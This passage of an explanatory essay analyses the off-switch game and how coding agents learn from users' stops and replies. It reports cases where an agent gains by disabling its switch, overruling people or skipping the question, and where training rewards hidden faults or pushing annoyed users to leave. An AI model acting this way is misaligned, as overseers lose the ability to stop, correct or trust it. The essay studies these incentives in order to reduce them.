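Suppose U is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Acting is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 on average, and switching off is also worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which the robot would lose by disabling the switch.

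Waiting for a rational person to decide is never worse than the alternatives, because the result is always the larger of U and 0. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Even if the robot sees a 90% chance of +1 and a 10% chance of -1, acting is worth 0.8 on average and waiting is worth 0.9.

The argument works only if stops depend on what the person wants. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant, Rob, is considering booking a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Asking is worth 18, because Alice refuses whenever the booking would be bad for her, which is 40% of the time. Now suppose a power cut also stopped the booking 40% of the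 time, but regardless of what she wanted. Waiting would then be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, so Rob would do better to prevent the power cut.

A penalty for being stopped can remove the robot's reason to wait, even when the person is rational. In the example with +1 and −1, a penalty of c for each stop reduces the value of waiting to 0.5 − 0.5c. Once c exceeds 1, the robot does better by acting without asking.

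The game also changes the meaning of stops unrelated to mistakes. If a user stops an agent because they have had enough help, the stop correctly signals that continuing is worth less to them than stopping now, and it is not a criticism of the work so far.

### What the agent can learn from a stop

The off-switch game explains why an agent would accept a stop, but not what it should conclude for its next task. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general rule. They treat human behaviour as a roughly rational choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. A learner can then compare candidate rewards, meaning different hypotheses about what the person wants, by how likely each one makes the observed choice:

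probability of a choice under candidate reward r = exp(β × r(choice)) / sum of exp(β × r(option)) over all the options

Here r(option) is the value of the run that the option leads to, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, so the learner can infer nothing from the choice. The learner multiplies its earlier belief in each candidate by the probability of the person's choice under that candidate, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

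A person watching an agent can either stop the run where it is or let the agent finish it. Suppose that for a programmer, finishing the run is worth 2 less than stopping if the payment code is off limits, and 1 more if it isn't. With β = 1, the programmer presses stop 88% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. An agent that initially put the chance that the code was off limits at 20% should raise that estimate to 45% after one stop, and to 73% after a second, independent one.

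Stopping the agent and letting it continue both include the same steps up to the click. If a run's value is the sum of the values of its steps, those steps cancel out, and the stop is evidence only about what the agent would have done next. The agent's sensible file reads therefore keep the credit they would lose if a penalty covered the whole run. But damage already done cancels out too. If the programmer notices a bad edit 100 steps later and presses stop, under this version of the rule the stop counts against the steps still to come, not the edit. The developer also has to estimate how the run would have continued, as in truncation.

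People judge an agent partly by what they expected of it. Jeon and colleagues therefore interpret a punishment as evidence that the run was worse than the person expected, rather than as a fixed negative number. By the same logic, if users expect more of an agent as it improves, they might stop it as often as before.

A stop reveals more if the user could have corrected the agent instead. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a grid that contained lava. In one layout, every available correction would have sent the robot through the lava, so the simulated person usually switched it off. A robot that took the unused corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the stop. Similarly, a programmer who stops a run when they could have typed "leave the payment files alone" may think the whole approach is wrong.

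That conclusion is risky if the user didn't really weigh the alternatives. In simulation, a robot that assumed a deliberate choice made considerably worse inferences when the person chose at random between stopping and correcting. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that some mistakes about which options the person had do no harm on average, while others change what the robot learns. Such mistakes are easy to make with coding agents, because users often have no more precise control than the stop button, or don't know that one exists.

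### People who stop the wrong thing

Real people sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Then

value of acting = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

value of waiting = p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e

Waiting is better than acting only when e, the person's error rate, is below 1 − p, the probability the robot assigns to the action being bad. If the robot assigns a 50% probability to the action being good, waiting is better as long as the person does better than chance. At 99%, the person must be wrong less than 1% of the time.

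*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that the general case depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the chance that the person decides correctly in each case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

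Even a small error rate can make asking worse than acting. In a second version of the hotel example, Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. Neth calculates that Rob does better to book without asking if more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading. At 2%, Rob would lose nothing by listening to Alice, but he would book whatever she answered. An agent can therefore value information from people without letting them decide.

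One reply is that an agent should sometimes overrule a person who is probably making a mistake. *The Veto Variable* (2026) analyses human override as a cost to an agent whatever its goal. It cites work by Smitha Milli and colleagues showing that an agent with a good model of a person's preferences can serve them better than one that always obeys. Neth accepts that overruling Alice is rational from Rob's point of view, but points out that the decision is only as good as Rob's initial beliefs about her. Specifying those beliefs correctly is presumably as hard as specifying the right reward, the difficulty the off-switch game was meant to avoid. Rare failures may also matter a great deal if the action is irreversible.

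### An agent that becomes certain

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain of U. A robot that already knows U has nothing to learn from the person, and *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* notes that it would be indifferent between acting and asking a rational person. If the person might make a mistake, a robot that is certain of U does better to decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, with people of limited rationality, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

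Ignoring a stop does little harm if the robot's certainty is justified, because the robot does what the person would have chosen. Misplaced certainty is dangerous because the robot will attribute every objection to human error. More stops won't change its estimate of what the person wants if it has already ruled out the possibility that they are correct.

Making the robot less certain doesn't solve this on its own. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the robot's uncertainty in a simulation, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Additional doubt made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and it lost more usefulness when it had more possible actions. A coding agent has a huge number of possible actions, so adding artificial doubt could make it much less useful.

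The game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. A coding agent has many such sources, including the project's documentation and its user's earlier messages.

### An agent that knows more than the person

Even a rational person can make a worse decision than the agent if the agent has seen something they haven't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an agent with code for deleting some files. The code is either legacy or modern, and the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. All four combinations are equally likely. The agent knows only the type of code, and the person knows only the version. Running the code has these payoffs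 for both of them:

| Version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff from running the code is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. Refusing gives 0, so the overall average is 1. The person does better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from a question that the code is modern, but still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The payoffs on versions 1.0 and 2.0 are 3 and −1 for legacy code and 0 and 5 for modern code, which average 1.75.

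Avoiding the off switch is the best policy here, and it benefits the person. But an agent that had misjudged the code would also run it without asking, so an observer who saw only that the agent didn't ask could not tell whether it had judged the code correctly.

Giving the person more information doesn't always make the agent ask more often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the agent always asks. When the person sees the whole number, the agent's best policy is to run one of the two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Letting the agent send a few more messages can also make it ask less often.

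The conflict disappears if the agent can pass on everything it has observed. Garber and colleagues prove that, in this case, at least one optimal policy is for the agent to always leave the decision to the person. Their proofs assume that the person is rational, that asking has no drawbacks and that there is only one decision to make. A coding agent can show its user a log of several hundred steps, but most users won't read it all.

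In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) addresses the problem by making deference a priority in its own right. The proposed agent has five separate aims and ranks its task last, below deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness and low impact. Nayebi proves that such an agent behaves as intended in a single round of the partially observable game. In the file example, it would presumably always ask, giving up 0.75 on average. Its deference wouldn't depend on staying uncertain, but the developer would need a reliable measure of each aim. A measure of deference learned from users' clicks would be noisy because the clicks are.

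### From the game to a model trained on logs

The robot in the off-switch game chooses whatever it expects to be best for the person. Penalizing a language model for stops does not train it to do this, even if the developer thinks of stops as evidence. To use a stop as evidence, the developer has to estimate from it how good the model's action was, then use that estimate as the reward instead of rewarding the model for not being stopped.

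A reward model that predicts stops doesn't provide this estimate, because it learns which runs get stopped instead of which runs are bad. In the made-up example with four ways of working, a reward model that predicted stops perfectly would score concealed work far above careless work, although both had the same error rate. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) derives a general version of this problem. If people judge a run from only part of what happened, training on their judgements rewards runs for how good they look to those people.

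A model of the user can correct some of this. The table below continues the payment-code example, in which the agent initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the code is off limits.

| What the user is like | Belief after a stop | Belief after no stop |
|---|---|---|
| Watches every run | 45% | 4% |
| Watches 30% of runs | 45% | 17% |
| Watches every run, but stops 10% for unrelated reasons | 39% | 4% |

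If the user is often away, the absence of a stop is much less informative, though a stop is still just as informative. Stops made for reasons unrelated to the quality of the run weaken the evidence from stops without changing what can be inferred from their absence. A developer who ignored whether the user was watching would therefore be far too confident that unstopped runs were good, and one who ignored why users stop runs would read too much into the stops.

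Robotics researchers have built models of this kind. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the chance that a person takes over a robot as follows:

chance of a takeover = Φ(value of the person's own action − value of what they expect the robot to do − c)

Φ turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort of taking over. The formula uses the robot's expected action because the person has to decide before seeing what it does. Someone is more likely to intervene when a robot reaches towards a glass jar than a plastic one, because more is at stake. The model also learns from the moments when nobody intervenes. In simulation, it matched or beat five other methods on four tasks after 15 episodes, but it had an advantage because the simulated people followed the same formula.

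Teegavarapu and colleagues found that human supervisors react to stalled progress. They also used simulated supervisors to rank six learning methods. Simulated supervisors that reacted to stalls produced the same ranking as real people, while the ranking from those that reacted to single bad actions matched less closely. A model of why users stop coding agents may similarly need to take into account the last several minutes of a run rather than its last step.

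*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* has the closest method for language models. It trains one model to estimate whether the user liked an answer and another to estimate whether a user who liked it would click "copy". When there is no click, it divides the answer's weight between "disliked" and "liked but not clicked". On three datasets, this raised the share of variation in users' true preferences that the reward model explained from 12% to 31%, from 15% to 52% and from 55% to 79%. The gain was largest when few users clicked on answers they liked. That is encouraging for stops, since users interrupt only a small share of the turns they object to.

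But the researchers simulated the clicks from existing ratings, and their proof that the method is unbiased holds only if its estimates of the possible explanations are correct. They also assumed that every copy signaled approval. The equivalent assumption, that every stop indicates a fault, is wrong too often to be safe.

Logs alone may not be enough to work out both how often runs are faulty and how often users notice the faults. If users stop 10% of runs, it might be that 10% are faulty and users notice every fault, or that half are faulty and users notice one in five. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that some ambiguity about what people value can remain even if the developer knows exactly how those people form their beliefs and judgements. *When Your AIs Deceive You* gives a case in which no model of the human leads to good results.

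Independent reviewers can help a developer estimate how many faulty runs users miss by checking a random sample of runs, including ones that nobody stopped. Suppose the reviewers find faults in 40% of the sample. If users stop 10% of runs, and all of those are faulty, then users catch one faulty run in four. The developer can then multiply the stop rate by four to estimate the share of runs that are faulty.

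This correction fails once training changes how easily users notice faults. If the next version is faulty just as often but users catch only one faulty run in eight, the stop rate falls to 5%. Multiplying by four then gives an estimated fault rate of 20%, half the true rate. The developer would therefore have to repeat the review for every new version.

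## Learning from what the user says after stopping

Users who stop an agent often go on to explain what was wrong. Suppose a coding agent starts installing software instead of editing the README, and the user stops it and types "edit the README, don't install anything". A developer could train on that message and ignore the stop click, because the message identifies both the mistake and the fix.

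Most messages are less helpful, and that user only repeated the original request. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) found 101 pieces of feedback in 223 chatbot conversations. In 37 of them the user repeated or rephrased the request, and in 24 they asked for something the answer should have included. Another 13 only pointed out an error, and 9 were positive. Only 18 pointed out an error and added information about it or how to fix it.

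### How a reply becomes a training signal

Language models can often correct an answer once they have read the user's complaint. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use this ability to work out which parts of the original answer were wrong:

1. The model answers a prompt.
2. The user replies.
3. The same model receives the prompt again, this time with the user's reply added as a "future user message". It doesn't write a new answer, but calculates how probable each token of its old answer is now.
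4. Training reinforces the tokens that became more probable and discourages those that became less probable.

signal for a token = log(probability with the reply / probability without it)

The method is called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher, and here the teacher is the same model with the reply added to its input.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that the answer should have been only YES or NO. After reading the complaint, the model would still begin with YES but would be less likely to continue. Suppose the probability of YES rises from 70% to 75%, and the probability of the comma after it falls from 60% to 5%. The signal is then +0.07 for YES and −2.48 for the comma. Training on this signal barely changes the probability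 of YES and strongly discourages the continuation, whereas a penalty on the whole answer would have made YES less likely too.

In the README case, the method should make the installation commands less likely and leave any sensible file reads as likely as before. It doesn't need a finished result, so it could work on interrupted runs. It also compares the same tokens with and without the reply, so the model can't simply learn that complete answers are better than fragments. But Kleine Buening and colleagues tested it on conversations, not on agents that users had interrupted.

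They also offer a theoretical argument that SDPO implicitly maximises what the user values. Under strong assumptions about how users reply and how the model interprets replies, the average signal for a whole answer is

average signal = r − log Z

Here r is the answer's value to the user, and Z is a normalising term that also depends on the answer. If one answer were worth five points more than another regardless of the user's reply, its r and log Z would both be five higher, so the signal would be the same for both answers. The argument therefore doesn't guarantee that training favours the answer the user values more.

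### Results on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on 14,000 real conversations users had with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. An earlier project had selected these conversations because they contained signs of feedback. The researchers also trained one model on the same number of randomly chosen conversations.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, selected conversations | Qwen3-8B, selected conversations | Qwen3-8B, random conversations |
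|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (maths and coding) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Most of the gains are small, but they seem to come from the users' replies. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the chatbots' answers from the selected conversations lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

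SDPO also adapted quickly to individual simulated users. For one who preferred concise, casual answers for beginners, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. But the researchers told the judge to consider only style, so this result doesn't show whether the answers were still accurate.

Specific feedback seems to help most. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) had a separate model criticise a solver's reasoning step by step. Training on these critiques beat training on a right-or-wrong reward by 16.11 percentage points and training on a reference solution by 5.27 points. Training on a reference solution pushes the model to change even its correct steps, because their wording differs from the reference. By the same logic, an agent might learn more from a user who names the wrong step than from one who pastes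 in a finished README.

### Scores and hints in OpenClaw-RL

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, extract two signals from whatever follows an agent's action, whether that is a user's reply or the output of a tool. A judge model produces both:

- The evaluative signal is a score of +1, 0 or −1 for the whole turn.
- The directive signal is a hint of one to three sentences, which the judge writes only if the reply contains a useful correction. The model then rescores its original tokens with the hint added to the prompt, much as in SDPO.

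The system trains on the sum of the two, with equal weights. Some hints change the probabilities so much that training becomes unstable. The judge therefore writes several hints, and the system picks the one that best preserves the model's original list of likely tokens. The system also caps the signal for each token.

In the main experiment, language models played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with preferences they didn't state at the start. The researchers counted how many sessions it took until the agent's first response satisfied the user three times in a row. For comparison, they tested Mem0, which stores notes about the user instead of training the model.

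| Method | Sessions with one model for all three users | Sessions with a separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Evaluative only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Directive only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Notes in memory (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Combining hints and scores worked best when the users shared a model, but with separate models it was no better than keeping notes. Hints alone were slow, probably because few replies contain a usable correction. The quality of the hints also matters. With a larger model, the combination took 12.5 sessions. When the system picked hints at random, it took 16.1, slightly worse than the 15.8 for scores alone.

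The users were also easy to satisfy. The teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, which the researchers measured as at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" The experiment therefore shows that the agent quickly learned a style, but not that its work improved.

The evaluative signal is a form of approval, since the judge, under its instructions, gives +1 if the user moves on or says thanks and −1 if they ask for a correction or any other change. If users object as often as they pressed stop in the earlier example with four ways of working, these scores again favour hiding faults over careful work. The hints can't counteract this, because users don't correct faults they haven't seen.

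Scores based on a tool's output are harder for an agent to influence through what it tells the user. When Wang and colleagues added step-by-step scores to the reward for the final result, performance rose from 0.19 to 0.25 on tool-calling tasks and from 0.31 to 0.33 on tasks in graphical interfaces.

### Worse results on harder questions

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether the content of a complaint adds anything to knowing that the user complained. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to replace ones that users had objected to. In one condition it saw only the original request, and in the other it also saw the old answer and the user's complaint. They then trained two small models to imitate the new answers.

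| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without → with the complaint | WildBench, without → with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.65 → 24.47 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 48.97 → 41.47 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 27.97 → 23.38 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.66 → 31.80 |

MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by researchers, while WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users. Including the complaint helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below the 26.0 it had before any training.

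Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already specify what the user wants. A model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow such requests less closely. If so, a coding agent trained on many corrections might add things its user never asked for.

These results don't directly contradict SDPO's, because Liu, Zhang and Choi trained models to imitate another model's rewritten answers, whereas SDPO adjusts the tokens of an existing answer. But SDPO's results were also weakest on difficult tasks. Maths and coding scores fell for the smaller model and for the one trained on random conversations. Both sets of results suggest that learning from complaints is less reliable on difficult tasks, where a coding agent most needs to improve.

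### A reward model built from replies

Researchers can also train a reward model on replies. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) first classified 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. They then had a language model sort a larger set into five levels of satisfaction, discarded the neutral level, and trained a reward model on the remaining 186,000 examples.

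The researchers used the resulting reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B. They had Llama write eight answers to each prompt, then trained it to prefer the answer the reward model scored highest over the one it scored lowest. Llama's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used a conventional reward model.

But a few labels strongly affected which responses the model preferred. Users sometimes complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. With the corrections, the smaller version of the reward model preferred an appropriate refusal 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without them. Praise can also mislead. Liu, Zhang and Choi found users praising chatbots for complying with requests the chatbots should have refused.

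It is also unclear how to label a follow-up question. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count it as negative if the user asks for something missing from the answer, while Peng and colleagues count relevant follow-up questions as positive because they see them as a sign of engagement. The second rule could reward an agent for leaving out a risk and explaining it only when asked.

Like a model that predicts stops, WildReward has no direct way to learn about faults that users miss.

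### When users thank the agent for failing

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens when a model keeps learning from its users for weeks. Two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. The study covers 127 of these training histories, some a year long, all with simulated users.

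In a simulated online shop, the smaller model started with a score of 13 out of 100. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the score rose to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts after reading the user's reaction, the score peaked at 52 around day 6 and fell to 5 by the end of the year.

Kongsilp then gave the job of scoring attempts to a separate model that read only the request and the user's reaction, and that stayed fixed during training. One version of this judge gave full marks to failed attempts when the user gave up politely. For example, it gave full marks when a shopper who wanted loafers left with nothing but thanked the agent warmly for trying. Three of the five models trained with this version learned from one to three such attempts on the first night and then collapsed, meaning that they almost stopped buying anything.

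A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and surrenders as success, down from 15.8%. Four of the five models trained with it scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with the true outcome. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at least 90% of their lessons were still correct. They learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 when the judge was given the true outcome, but Kongsilp did not establish that this caused the decline.

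Reading reactions more accurately doesn't help if the user can't see the result. In a customer-service test, customers couldn't check whether the agent had changed their booking correctly, and 80% of the attempts that the judge accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% when the judge relied on customers' reactions, and to 13% when it knew the true outcome, so the judge's errors don't explain the whole decline. The difference was clear on airline tasks, where the success rate was 35% with the true outcome and 2% with customers' reactions.

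If customers regularly thank agents for failed work, more data won't correct the resulting error. A few such cases among millions of conversations would do little harm.

Kongsilp suggests learning from actions such as cancellations and returned purchases, because "actions carry no courtesy". This also applies to stops, since few people interrupt an agent to be polite. The stop could show when the user objected, and the user's next message could give the reason, without either being used as a score.

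### What happens to the incentive to avoid stops

The table compares three approaches: a penalty for each stop, SDPO, and scores like those in OpenClaw-RL. Its entries are inferred from how each method works, because none of these studies measured stop avoidance.

| What the user does | Penalty for each stop | SDPO | Reply scored as good or bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the agent and explains the fault | The whole run loses reward | The faulty steps become less likely | The turn scores −1 |
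| Stops the agent and leaves | The whole run loses reward | No signal | No score |
| Misses the fault and starts another task | No penalty | Almost no signal | The turn scores +1 |
| Misses the fault and thanks the agent | No penalty | May reinforce the faulty work | The turn scores +1 |

SDPO removes the agent's most direct incentive to prevent a stop, because a user who stops it and explains why doesn't impose a fixed penalty on the run. If the user moves on to something unrelated, the signal is close to zero. For example, when someone who had requested an email next asked for 27 × 4, the model's assessment of the email hardly changed. Hiding a fault from a user who then changes the subject therefore brings almost no reward, although Kleine Buening and colleagues occasionally saw weakly positive signals in such cases.

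Faults that users don't notice go uncorrected, and praise can reinforce them. If a user replies "perfect, exactly what I needed" to a summary that leaves out a failed test, the model may assign the summary a higher probability after seeing that reply. Users can also ask for concealment without meaning to. After "stop listing errors and just give me the code", the model would probably assign its error reports a lower probability, and training would discourage them.

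SDPO could learn nothing from 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in the selected dataset, because they ended after one answer. When a developer scores users' replies instead, the agent can even benefit from silence. A complaint counts as −1, but a user who gives up and leaves produces no score, so the agent can avoid the penalty by making annoyed users leave, much as Composer did with broken tool calls.

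The user may also be wrong. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites work by Kim and Khashabi, who found that models give in more easily when an objection arrives as a follow-up message, and when it includes detailed reasoning, even if the conclusion is wrong. SDPO presents the user's reply as guidance, so a confident but mistaken programmer could train the model to abandon correct code. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO can't distinguish benign from adversarial feedback, and suggest adding principles to the prompt used when the model rescores its answer.

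A user's explanation may be correct but apply only once. "Don't install anything" is right for this README, but an agent that learned it as a general rule would fail at tasks that require new software. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) gives the model a running list of hypotheses about the user, both when it answers and when it rescores the answer, so that the model can tie what it learns to that user's preferences.

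*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns users' corrections into written rules instead of retraining the model. The system records where each rule applies and, where possible, checks the agent's later work against it. Instructions meant for a single task don't become rules. In a preliminary test on real corrections, agents that retrieved past corrections from the memory system Mem0 violated 57.5% of the applicable preferences, compared with 29.9% for agents given rules with explicit checks. Because the model's weights don't change, stops can't train it to avoid being stopped. But the rules come only from users' corrections, so faults that nobody notices go uncorrected.
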